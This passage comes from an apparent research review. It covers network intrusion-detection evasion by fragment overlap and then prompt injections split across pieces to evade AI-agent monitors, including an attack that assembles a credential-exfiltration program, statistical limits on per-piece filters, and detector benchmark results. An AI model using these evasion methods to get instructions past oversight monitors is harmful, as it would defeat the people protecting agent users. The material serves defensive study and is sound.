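An attacker can change this by opening gaps deliberately. If the attacker spreads the gaps over many connections, each one looks like an ordinary lost packet, and the device can't easily tell the attacker's connections from legitimate ones. Dharmapurikar and Paxson concluded that careful design can greatly reduce the damage but not eliminate it, so they calculated how many compromised machines an attacker would need to disrupt more legitimate connections than the operator will accept. An operator can use this figure to decide how much memory is worth buying.

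Memory was also a commercial problem. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) reports that buyers expected a device to track a million connections at once. Each connection needs at least 128 bits, so a million need at least 128 megabits, and the paper estimates that normalization raises this about tenfold. The device reassembles every connection to catch a few bad ones.

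Their alternative, Split-Detect, cuts the signature into pieces and searches each packet for any of them. Suppose a signature has 12 letters and the device searches for three pieces of four letters each. To keep any piece from appearing whole in a packet, the attacker has to split all three, which spreads the signature over at least four packets. The middle packets can then carry no more than six letters each, which makes them conspicuously small. When the device detects a whole piece, a very small packet or packets out of order, it diverts the connection to a slower processor that does full reassembly. It also diverts all IP fragments, which made up a fraction of a percent of the traffic.

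On recorded traffic, this method of avoiding reassembly in the network needed about 10% of the processing and storage of a conventional device. Varghese and colleagues also proved that it catches every way of splitting a signature, but only under three assumptions. The signature has to be an exact string or a pattern of fixed length, which rules out attacks that can be reworded. The device has to be allowed to miss the beginning and end of the signature. And the destination's software has to check for conflicting retransmissions, because otherwise an attacker could send large overlapping packets that each add only one new letter. They thought this last assumption was probably unavoidable.

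### Learning how each machine reassembles

A site can also leave the traffic alone and give the detector the information it lacks. In 2003, Shankar and Paxson developed a method called active mapping, which probes the machines on a network in advance and records how far away each one is and which rules it uses for ambiguous packets. The detector then looks up the destination's profile and reassembles the traffic by the same rules. This avoids the side effects of normalization, and the lookup adds very little work for each packet. According to a post in the *IDS mailing list archives*, the detector Snort appeared to be taking this approach, with a companion product building the profiles.

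The profiles are hard to keep correct. Handley and colleagues had already doubted that a large site could build such a database, and noted that the detector would also need a model of every variant of every operating system on the site. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network (2017)* describes a large network where a table of machines was unmanageable because some servers hid many machines behind a single address and the network frequently reassigned addresses. A mapping tool had once been available, but its developers no longer supported it. The researchers set Snort to treat every destination as a Windows machine, so it could misread ambiguous traffic to any other system.

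Aubard and colleagues describe the same burdens for today's detectors. Developers have to retest operating systems as they change, and operators have to assign the right rules to hundreds of machines or more. They suggest automating the work by identifying operating systems from their traffic, and choosing rules for each connection rather than each address.

### Following several readings in parallel

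If the detector cannot determine which reading is right, it can analyze all of them. This works well when the number of readings is small and fixed. Early in a login over Telnet, an old protocol for remote access, either the backspace or the delete character may erase the last letter typed. The detector can run one analysis for each possibility, and one of the two will be correct however many characters the user types.

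This approach fails when an attacker makes the number of possible readings grow exponentially, and faulty but innocent traffic can cause the same growth. The post in the *IDS mailing list archives* calls it "fundamentally limited". It is best used alongside the other methods, for the few ambiguities with only two or three possible outcomes.

### Inspecting on the machine itself

A detector on the destination machine can read the data after the machine reassembles it, which removes the ambiguity. Handley and colleagues acknowledged this, but called the approach "tantamount to giving up on network intrusion detection". A few network detectors can cover a whole site cheaply, while host-based inspection requires software on every machine and people to maintain it. Varghese and colleagues add that administrators can't rely on that software being up to date, particularly when another organization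 controls the machine.

Ptacek and Newsham noted that host-based detectors of the 1990s also had limited information, because they worked from the operating system's logs, which recorded little about low-level network events. The post in the *IDS mailing list archives* mentions a compromise, published in 2005, in which the host sends information to the network detector in real time. The network detector keeps its broad view and also gets facts it can't observe itself.

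Encryption strengthens the case for host-based inspection. A detector in the middle of the network cannot search an encrypted stream for signatures without the keys, however well it reassembles the packets, but the destination has to decrypt the data to use it. Encryption also limits the attacks described here, since Aubard and colleagues note that an overlap can hide the attacker's data from the detector only if that data travels unencrypted. They add that an attacker could still use overlaps while two machines are setting up encryption, to corrupt the detector's record of the certificates they exchange.

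### What today's detectors still get wrong

Defenders had largely solved plain splitting within a decade. By 2006, according to Varghese and colleagues, independent laboratories were testing commercial products with standard evasion tools, and all the major vendors appeared to have passed. Operators still have to configure reassembly. Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits*, a page of firewall documentation updated in July 2025, recommends enabling it and also describes Jolt2, an attack that floods the reassembling device with copies of one fragment.

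The remaining trouble is with conflicting data. One of several causes is that the detectors' rules are old. Snort and Suricata took theirs from research published in 2005 and 2007. In the past ten years, five of the six operating system families that Aubard and colleagues tested have changed how they reassemble at least one protocol. Debian 8 and Debian 9, two versions of a Linux system, gave the same result in only 44% of the IPv4 tests. Snort's default setting for IP, which is meant to imitate Linux, gave a different result from the latest Debian in 66% of those tests. The researchers tested default settings because they thought these were closest to what most sites use.

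Not every mismatch lets an attack through. Windows and Linux now ignore some kinds of overlapping fragments that the detectors still reassemble. That can cause a false alarm, but it doesn't hide anything, because the destination never receives the data. Aubard and colleagues worked out which operating systems an attacker could reach undetected, using pairs of overlapping fragments or TCP segments and assuming that the operator had chosen the right rules where the detector offers a choice:

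| Detector | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | None | None | Solaris |
| Suricata | FreeBSD, OpenBSD | None | Solaris |
| Zeek | FreeBSD, OpenBSD | Windows, Linux, Solaris, FreeBSD, OpenBSD | Linux, Solaris, FreeBSD, OpenBSD |

By this measure, a well-configured Snort or Suricata does fairly well, and Zeek, which has a single set of rules, does much worse. But the table covers only pairs. In one set of TCP tests, Suricata's Linux rules matched Debian 12 on every pair but failed on 21 of 409 arrangements of three segments. This is partly because Linux tries to merge neighbouring segments to save memory. Debian keeps the new data when a longer segment starts at the same position as an earlier one, but keeps the old data when the new segment starts partway through. If the earlier segment has already merged with the one before it, the new segment starts partway through the merged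 block, so Debian keeps the old data instead.

Ordinary programming errors are another cause. Aubard and colleagues found eight, including some that left gaps in the text that Suricata and Snort searched, where a signature would go unnoticed. Suricata's developers partly fixed theirs, and Snort's did not respond to the report. One error in OpenBSD made the system sometimes answer before it had received all the fragments. It came from code that the developers added in 2018 to protect fragment handling against denial-of-service attacks, and they have since fixed the error.

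Tuning for speed can also matter. In the thesis *Lost in Reassembly*, Oprea (2025) tested 720 sequences of overlapping IPv6 fragments against several operating systems and Suricata, and found inconsistencies, particularly when the sender retransmitted fragments. According to Aubard and colleagues' summary, an attacker could exploit these differences against Windows 10, OpenBSD 7.4 and FreeBSD 14.0 when Suricata ran on Linux with settings recommended for extreme performance.

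The ban on overlapping IPv6 fragments has not removed the ambiguity. Four of the network programs that Aubard and colleagues tested complied perfectly, but they were small ones for embedded devices and similar uses, and most of them can't reassemble IPv6 fragments at all. The large operating systems, Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, discarded a sequence containing all nine kinds of overlap, as the rule requires, but accepted most of the same overlaps when tested one at a time. A developer who ran only the combined test would wrongly conclude that the system obeyed the rule.

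Aubard and colleagues recommend that all operating systems adopt the same policy, such as always keeping the data that arrived first, so that the ambiguity gradually disappears as people upgrade. Until then, they want detectors to raise an alarm whenever more than two fragments or TCP segments overlap. Advice for security staff from the SANS Internet Storm Center favors normalizing the traffic, but also suggests alerting on any overlapping fragments or dropping them, because they should not exist in normal traffic. The campus study gives some reason for caution about alarms, since its detector logged 2,615 fragment inconsistencies in a single measurement period, though some of those may have been attacks. Aubard and colleagues found no study of overlaps in real traffic more recent than 2008, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of these alarms would be false.

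## Does splitting an instruction defeat a filter that reads one piece at a time?

Splitting an instruction is often not enough to defeat a filter that reads one piece at a time. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that a trained detector could still tell the pieces of a simply split attack from harmless text fairly well. But it did no better than chance when each piece resembled ordinary text, and joining the pieces before scoring them did not help. They also proved a limit on what any filter can achieve if it sees only one piece at a time. The proof is sound, but their experiments only partly satisfy its conditions. An attacker may not need to split anything, because some popular detectors miss nearly all whole instructions when operators limit false alarms to 1%.

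### Harmless pieces and ordinary-looking pieces

Hu and Wang studied teams of agents that share a workspace. A planner hands out subtasks, other agents fetch data or write text, and a final agent combines the results and may run them. The attacker controls the content of one piece at each step, for a total of three pieces in the main experiments. The assembled pieces form a program that sends out login credentials. This attacker is in a stronger position than an outsider usually is in indirect prompt injection.

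Their definition of local benignness depends on the monitor's view, which is whatever the monitor can observe about a piece. Write v(x) for the view of a piece x, C for the process that assembles the pieces, and h for a test that returns 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. An attack with K pieces is locally benign if

h(v(x₁)) = h(v(x₂)) = … = h(v(x_K)) = 0, but h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1.

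Local benignness doesn't guarantee that a filter will fail. A filter can still flag a harmless piece that looks odd, for instance because its format is unlike anything else in the user's inbox. For the filter to be unable to detect the pieces, they must also be statistically hard to distinguish from the harmless text it normally reads. The proof uses only this second condition, and local benignness just ensures that there is a real attack to miss.

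### The limit on any one-piece filter

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event, and it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. As an invented example, suppose that a filter can only sort texts into three types:

| What the filter observes | Share of harmless texts | Share of attack pieces |
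|---|---|---|
| A plain statement | 90% | 88% |
| A mention of a file | 9% | 9% |
| An order to do something | 1% | 3% |

No type, and no combination of types, differs by more than two percentage points between the two columns, so the distance is 0.02.

Hu and Wang's bound is

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

To prove it, let A(o) be the probability that an attack piece produces the observation o, and H(o) the probability that a harmless text does. Let f(o) be the probability that the filter flags o, which has to lie between 0 and 1. The true positive rate is the sum of f(o) × A(o) over all possible observations, and the false positive rate is the sum of f(o) × H(o). Subtracting one from the other gives

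true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ f(o) × [A(o) − H(o)].

1. For observations that are more common in harmless text, the bracket is negative. Dropping those terms can only make the sum larger or leave it unchanged.
2. For the remaining observations, the bracket is zero or positive. Since f(o) is at most 1, replacing it with 1 can also only make the sum larger or leave it unchanged.
3. The result is the total amount by which A exceeds H wherever A is larger, and this total is the total variation distance.

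In the example, a filter that flags every order and nothing else reaches the limit exactly, flagging 1% of harmless texts and 3% of attack pieces. No filter that reads one piece at a time can do better at the same false positive rate, so at least 97% of the attack pieces get through. Even at a false positive rate of 10%, such a filter can flag at most 12% of attack pieces.

The proof assumes nothing about how the filter works, so a larger model or more training data can't beat the limit as long as the view stays the same. But two filters that scan the same text may have different views of it. A filter that only counts words, for example, discards most of what a piece contains. If the distance is tiny in word counts but large in the full text, a better filter would help even though it still reads one piece at a time. The limit applies to every one-piece filter only if the distance is small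 in the complete text of the piece.

The same reasoning limits AUROC. At a distance of d, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most d and cannot exceed 1, so AUROC is at most ½ + d − d²/2. For d = 0.02 that is 0.5198, barely above chance. Before the formula was applied to agents, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to argue that detectors of AI-written text would get worse as that text became more like human writing.

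*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that the conclusion was too pessimistic, because a detector can judge many sentences from one account together. The distance between the two sources then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of sentences grows.

A split instruction may have only a few pieces, so this kind of accumulation doesn't gain much. If three pieces vary independently and each has a distance of 0.02, the distance for all three together is at most 0.06. A filter that reads the pieces together can gain far more from how they depend on each other. Suppose two pieces each contain a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both in attacks and in harmless traffic. The distance for each piece is then 0, so a filter that reads only one of them can't tell attacks from harmless traffic. But if the digits always match in attacks and never match in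 harmless traffic, the distance for the pair is 1, and a filter that reads both can identify every attack.

### Raising an alarm if any piece looks suspicious

An operator will normally run the filter on every piece and stop the task if it flags any of them. Hu and Wang extend their bound to this arrangement. They assume that the filter applies one fixed rule to each piece, with no memory of the others. If each of K pieces has a false positive rate of α and a distance of at most d, then for the task as a whole:

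- the false positive rate is at most K × α
- the true positive rate is at most K × (α + d)

Both follow because the chance of at least one event happening is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the filter's errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the false positive rate is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^K.

With three pieces, a false positive rate of 1% for each and a distance of 0.02, the filter catches at most 9% of attacks and wrongly stops up to 3% of harmless tasks. To wrongly stop no more than 1% of harmless three-piece tasks, an operator has to cut the rate for each piece to about 0.33%, and the filter then catches at most 7% of attacks. If the operator instead sets the rate for each piece, α, to 1/K, the filter will wrongly stop about 63% of harmless tasks when the number of pieces, K, is large.

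These figures overstate the filter's performance, because they assume that a harmless task has only as many texts as the attack has pieces. An agent may read 50 tool outputs, of which the attacker supplies three. If errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate on each output would then stop about 40% of harmless tasks, but the filter would still have only three chances to catch the attack.

The extension doesn't cover a monitor that scores the pieces jointly or one that adjusts its rule based on what it has already read.

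### How detection changed with what the monitor could see

Before testing split attacks, Hu and Wang checked whether high scores on an existing benchmark reflected real detection. The benchmark, R-Judge, contains records of agents behaving safely or unsafely. A classifier that used only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the attacks had the same length as the harmless records, its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level. They therefore built a test that let them control how much evidence each piece contained while keeping the assembled attack the same.

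They compared three kinds of monitor. The first raises an alarm only if it can trace data along a visible path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The second scores one piece at a time on statistical features such as its length and wording. The third scores the assembled set. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs, with similar conditions grouped together:

| Evidence left in each piece | Data-path monitor | One-piece monitor | Assembled view |
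|---|---|---|---|
| A visible data path and a suspicious encoding | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.00 |
| A suspicious encoding only | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fainter traces | 0.50 | 0.63–0.71 | 1.00 |
| None intended (locally benign) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The attack was split in every row, so splitting cannot explain why the monitor that reads one piece at a time did well in the second row and badly in the last. It did better in the second row because each piece revealed more about the attack.

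The perfect scores in the last column confirm that the experiment was working, but they aren't evidence of a usable defence. The researchers had planted a marker in the pieces so that the assembled view could identify which ones belonged together. The assembled view even scored 0.86 on a control in which the pieces did not assemble into anything, probably because of leftover differences in length.

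They then repeated the comparison outside their own test, on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Its segment-level filter is a Protect AI classifier that scores each tool output and stops the agent if it detects an injection. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 on simply split attacks but fell to about 0.50 on locally benign pieces. It gave those pieces an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for harmless outputs.

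Joining the locally benign pieces into one text left the AUROC at about 0.50. The comparison with network traffic is weaker here because reassembling a TCP stream restores the exact attack string for the detector to find, while joined tool outputs may still contain nothing that the classifier has learned to recognize.

A different way of examining the pieces together did work. A fixed rule tested whether they could be grouped and ordered into a single object, and it separated attacks from harmless outputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. This shows that the evidence existed and the classifier wasn't using it. But because the test was constructed, the score gives little indication of how often such a rule would raise false alarms on the numbered lists, message threads and multi-part documents in an ordinary office.

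### What happened when agents ran the attacks

A detector's score matters only if it leads to a blocked attack, so Hu and Wang also ran the locally benign attack from start to finish on four openly available models, 50 times each. They set each monitor's threshold to allow about 5% false alarms. The last column is for a gate that decodes the assembled pieces just before the agent executes them:

| Model | Success with no defence | Success with a one-piece or data-path monitor | Success with the decoding gate |
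|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The one-piece monitor blocked none of these attacks, although it had blocked every attack whose pieces still had suspicious traces. The gate blocked them all, but with 50 runs per model, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. The researchers had also configured the gate in advance with the attacker's method of encoding the pieces, which a defender would rarely know. They describe the gate as a ceiling on what is possible, not as something to deploy.

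The success rates are not very stable. In a second set of runs under different generation conditions, Llama-3.1-8B carried out the attack every time instead of 58% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B dropped to 68%. The pattern across monitors was the same in both sets.

They then gave monitors access to all the pieces but not to the encoding, using Qwen2.5-14B:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
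| Reads all pieces, no decoding | 0 |
| Reads all pieces, tries standard decoders | 0 |
| Reads all pieces, asks a language model to guess the hidden content | 6 |
| AgentDojo's detector, applied to the full record | 10 |
| Decoding gate, told the encoding | 50 |

A monitor that flagged 5% of tasks at random would block two or three of the 50, so blocking six or ten is a small improvement.

The language model's result is more encouraging than the table suggests. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether the pieces concealed something and what it might be. It answered yes for 76% of attacks and 34% of harmless tasks. The six blocked attacks come from scoring its attempts to reconstruct the program, which usually failed. Its yes-or-no answers raised far too many false alarms to use directly, but the rates differ by 42 percentage points, so by the same bound, the distance between attacks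 and harmless tasks must be at least 0.42 when a monitor reads all the pieces.

The failure also occurred with a second, independently published encoding. No monitor without the decoding key blocked any of the 50 attacks, while the gate blocked all of them.

### Where the experiments and the bound part ways

Hu and Wang measured AUROC in these tests and did not estimate the total variation distance. A high AUROC proves that the distance is large, because the distance is at least AUROC minus ½, but an AUROC near 0.50 could come from either a small distance or a poor detector. Their experiments therefore show only that particular detectors failed. The bound shows that all one-piece detectors would fail if the distance were small, but nobody checked whether it was.

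Some of their results suggest the condition did not hold. In the controlled test, the one-piece monitor scored 0.60 on locally benign pieces. If that average is accurate, the distance was at least 0.10, five times the figure in the worked example. The same monitor caught only 2% to 3% of these attacks, whether the allowed false-alarm rate was 1%, 5% or 10%. At the 10% rate, flagging texts at random would have caught 10% of them, so the monitor was flagging harmless texts more often than attack pieces, which means the two were distinguishable.

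An experiment that varied the number of pieces gave a more extreme result. With two, three or five pieces, the one-piece monitor had an AUROC of 0.000, which means it rated every harmless text as more suspicious than every attack piece. Reversing its scores would have produced a perfect detector, so the bound does not explain the monitor's failure. It was still a real failure, because a defender with no examples of the attack would have no reason to reverse the scores. With ten pieces, the ranking reversed and the monitor caught 90% of the attacks, so using more pieces does not necessarily make an attack harder to detect.

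The choice of one-piece detector also mattered. In a test where each piece contained part of the program, the statistical monitor performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.504. A simple check for program code, applied to the same pieces one at a time, scored 1.000. Hu and Wang report this result but treat it as a quirk of that test, and they rely on the AgentDojo result to show that a strong detector also fails. That is reasonable, but it means their broadest claim depends largely on one classifier from 2024.

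Most of the evidence also concerns code. In one experiment, researchers removed the planted marker and trained a monitor only on harmless records, to test whether the assembled text would still look unusual. The monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.874 across four ways of marking the pieces, including ones it had not encountered before. It was much weaker as a working filter, catching 6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 25% at 5%. Its success depended almost entirely on how much of the text looked like code, and its AUROC fell to 0.465 when the researchers removed that feature.

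This causes both false alarms and missed attacks. When the harmless traffic included real programming work, a monitor that looked for code structure ranked the harmless code above the attack and scored 0.09. When the hidden instruction was in plain language, the strict version of the trained monitor scored 0.41, compared with 0.96 for code. The decoding gate separated harmless code from the attack, but only with a suitable threshold. In tests without code, harmless tasks scored at most 0.12 on the gate's scale, while harmless code averaged 0.90 and the attack scored 1.24. A threshold that looked safe on ordinary office text could therefore block legitimate programming work.

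Hu and Wang's main claim excludes covert plain-language instructions that the agent assembles itself, pieces spread over sessions, longer tasks, and attackers who fully adapt to the monitor. The first case is the closest to the split instructions that an email or web agent would encounter. The bound still holds mathematically in that case, but the experiments don't show how small an attacker can make the distance while keeping the pieces useful to the agent.

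### Whole instructions often get through anyway

An attacker has a reason to split an instruction only if the filter would catch it whole. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 available detectors on whole injections, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. On AgentDojo, the detectors caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of the injections. Five caught less than 10%, four caught between 20% and 28%, and six caught more than 60%.

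To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without involving a language model, so no injection could have influenced them. The same calls, replayed with attacks planted in the data, gave the injected examples. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. Some of the results are below. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the detector would stop at its default threshold:

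| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
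| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

The first row helps interpret Hu and Wang's AgentDojo result, because it covers Protect AI v2, the classifier that comes with that benchmark. They found that it still detected simple splitting, with an AUROC above 0.8, but AUROC also counts thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught 0.5% of whole injections, which is worse than flagging texts at random, so an attacker would gain nothing by splitting an instruction at this threshold.

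At a looser setting, the detector catches more injections but also flags more harmless inputs. *PromptArmor* (2025) found that a Protect AI classifier missed 22% of injections on AgentDojo and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless inputs. It reduced attack success from 55% to 19%. Liu found a similar false alarm rate, 30% of harmless tool outputs. Because AgentDojo tasks involve about three and a half outputs each, these false alarms stopped 69% of the tasks. In an example from PIGuard, the detector gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that merely confirmed a password change.

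Training data explains much of the variation. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, so its 95.1% on that benchmark reflects training on similar text, the same problem Munirathinam identified in another detector's published scores. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short standalone prompts, which was not enough for it to detect them reliably inside tool outputs. There it caught 52.1% of the instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training set and the benchmarks, but the set did contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks.

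If detectors work mainly on text that resembles their training examples, a detector trained on whole instructions will probably do worse on pieces. This is an inference, because Liu tested only whole instructions. It also implies that splitting would matter most against the better detectors, such as Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2, since Protect AI v2 at a strict threshold gives an attacker no obstacle to get around.

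Detectors can also miss instructions that are whole and in one place but don't look like attacks. Nearly every detector did badly on BIPIA's task-irrelevant injections, which ask the model to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these after training on similar examples. The next best, an older version of Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and the others whose results Liu broke down by type caught at most 20%.

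Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The models still judged one output at a time, but they could compare it with the request. They caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors caught. A small detector that could also accept the user's request performed worse at the strict threshold when given it, perhaps because its developers had neither documented that use nor trained the detector for it.

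All these detection rates are probably higher than the detectors would achieve in real use. The attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would do better. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms, which an operator can't do in advance.

An instruction that gets past the filter does harm only if the agent also carries it out. Hu and Wang left Mistral-7B out of their results because it almost never completed the attack, even with no defence. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did rather than what filters caught. Averaged over seven models, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with fixed splits, 32.8% with whole instructions tuned against the agent, and 61.4% with tuned splits.

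### How rarely benchmarks include split instructions

Most published defences have been tested little against split instructions, because their benchmarks seldom contain any. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine prompt injection benchmarks by nine properties, including whether each attack used one payload or several. Attacks with several payloads appeared mainly in benchmarks built to study them. They cite StepJack, which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen and spreads each attack over several pieces of outside content.

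A large benchmark can still cover few kinds of attack. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attack texts from a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios involving an email assistant. Testing a filter on all of them shows a lot about how it handles different wordings, but much less about how it handles other kinds of attack.

Combinations of properties are even rarer. Each of the nine properties has two possible values, so there are 36 pairs of properties and 144 combinations of their values. The nine benchmarks together contain no test cases for 19 of these combinations, or 13%. Of the 36 combinations that pair the less common values of two properties, such as a split attack that is also hidden from the user, 15 are missing. A defence could therefore do well on all nine benchmarks without being tested on any of the missing combinations.

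A researcher can test encoded instructions simply by encoding the attacks already in a benchmark. Testing split instructions usually requires changing the benchmark itself, since it needs more than one place where an attacker can write and a task that leads the agent to read them all. Chang and colleagues compared defences on 40 cases that extended AgentDojo. They didn't include splitting because they chose properties that AgentDojo's existing environment could support without changing how attacks reach the agent.

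## Does reading the pieces together solve the problem?

Reading the pieces together solves part of the problem. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) split an instruction across three product reviews and mixed them with seven genuine ones. Their detector missed 32% of the planted reviews in one version of the attack and 64% in another when it read the reviews one at a time, but only 2% and 4% when it read them in growing groups. Reading the pieces together helps only if the monitor can recognize the assembled text, and Hu and Wang's test of simple joining showed that it may not. Longer inputs can also surround an attack with more harmless text, which makes most monitors less accurate.

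### Cutting text where the meaning shifts

PromptLocate, a tool by Jia and colleagues, starts from text that a detector has already flagged. It tries to find the exact words the attacker added, so that an operator can remove them or trace who wrote them.

The tool first cuts the text into segments. Within each sentence, it compares each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of the next word, and starts a new segment where the similarity falls below a threshold. This is meant to separate the attacker's words from the rest of the text while leaving enough of the instruction in one segment to recognize. In a test with injections at random positions, the segments averaged 11 words, while whole sentences averaged 18. Of the segments that contained any injected text, 72% contained nothing else, compared with 55% for whole sentences.

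Jia and colleagues expected that an instruction would sometimes straddle several segments even if the attacker hadn't tried to split it, because no way of cutting text is perfect. A detector that reads each segment alone may then find too little in any of them. Their detector is a version of DataSentinel, which gives a language model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that diverted it. DataSentinel rarely made mistakes on whole texts but missed 81% of the segments with injected content. After further training on 500 clean and 500 contaminated segments, it still missed 63%.

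### Searching in groups

PromptLocate avoids this weakness by testing segments in groups. It looks for the shortest run of segments, counting from the beginning of the text, that the detector flags. The last segment in that run completed the instruction. A binary search, which halves the remaining range after each test, needs about ten tests for a text with 1,000 segments instead of 1,000. The search assumes that a flagged run stays flagged as more text is added, which an imperfect detector doesn't guarantee.

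Suppose a text has five segments, with one piece of an instruction in segment 2 and the other in segment 4, and the detector flags only text that contains both. Testing the segments one at a time gives five clean results. The group search goes as follows:

| Test | Segments joined | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | Flagged | The text contains an instruction |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | Clean | The completing piece is in segment 4 or 5 |
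| 3 | 1 to 4 | Flagged | Segment 4 completes the instruction, so the tool marks it and sets it aside |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Clean | The search stops |

Removing segment 4 breaks the attack, but segment 2 stays in the text, and an investigator would overlook whoever wrote it. PromptLocate also wrongly marks segment 5, which is harmless. Injected instructions often come with data for the model to work on, and a detector can't recognize that data as part of an attack, so PromptLocate examines the text after each instruction it finds. It uses a small language model to estimate whether a stretch of that text makes the words after it less likely, which would suggest that the stretch doesn't belong. If it finds no boundary, as happens here, it marks everything up to the next instruction or the end of the text.

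The paper gives two slightly different descriptions of the search. In the main text, every test joins segments starting with the first. In the appendix's pseudocode, later tests leave out any run of segments that has tested clean. On the example above, the pseudocode would test segment 4 by itself, get a clean result and wrongly select segment 5. Only the main text's version can connect pieces on either side of a point where the search divides the text.

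### How much the group search adds

PromptLocate was accurate on the short texts in its main tests. Jia and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack, with 4,900 attacked texts for each, on a benchmark of seven language tasks. They scored how closely the words the tool marked matched the words the attacker had added, with 1 meaning an exact match. The average scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. On AgentDojo, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Removing the marked text there cut attack success from 92% to 5% in the messaging tasks and from 65% to zero in banking.

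They also compared the group search with testing each segment separately, using the same matching score:

| Detector | Segments tested singly | Segments tested in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model with a secret key | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| DataSentinel, retrained on segments | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Grouping segments helped a lot when the detector was trained on whole texts, but made almost no difference once it had been trained to judge segments. It slightly hurt the weakest detector, perhaps because joining segments added noise. But these attacks contained whole instructions, which were split only when the tool cut the text into segments.

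In the review experiment the attacker did the splitting, and retraining wasn't enough. The experiment covered 30 products and two attacks, one with handwritten phrasing and one that a computer had optimized against the model:

| Method | Handwritten: planted reviews missed | Handwritten: genuine reviews flagged | Optimized: planted reviews missed | Optimized: genuine reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
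| DataSentinel, one review at a time | 69% | 60% | 82% | 19% |
| Retrained DataSentinel, one at a time | 32% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Retrained DataSentinel, in groups | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

This is good evidence that reading reviews in groups can catch a split instruction, but the test covered a favourable case. There was only one instruction, and its three pieces were in consecutive reviews. Together they formed an ordinary injection of the kind the detector had trained on, unlike Hu and Wang's locally benign pieces. Every product also had planted reviews, so the experiment can't show how often the method raises false alarms. The attack changed the model's summary for 30% of products in the handwritten version and 57% in the optimized one.

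Jia and colleagues then designed eight attacks against PromptLocate. Four interfered with how it cuts text, two targeted the detector, and two broke its assumptions about injected data. The matching score stayed between 0.86 and 0.96, and removing the marked text took away most of each attack's effect. None of the eight combined splitting with pieces that read like ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that an attack that gets past the detector also gets past the search, since PromptLocate runs only on text that has already been flagged.

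It is also slow, taking about 11 seconds to locate an injection on a modest graphics processor and six on a powerful one. That is tolerable for investigating a flagged email, but not for screening everything an agent reads.

### Comparing each sentence with the user's request

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, a tool that compares every sentence with the user's request. PromptLocate's search doesn't use that request to decide which segments look suspicious. SONAR relies on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. A small model estimates the probability of each relation. SONAR then subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, so a pair with 5% entailment and 65% contradiction scores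 −0.60.

The tool then works in five steps:

1. It scores each sentence in the outside text against the user's request. Most ordinary facts score near zero, because a request for a summary neither implies nor contradicts a company's revenue. A command to abandon the summary scores well below zero.
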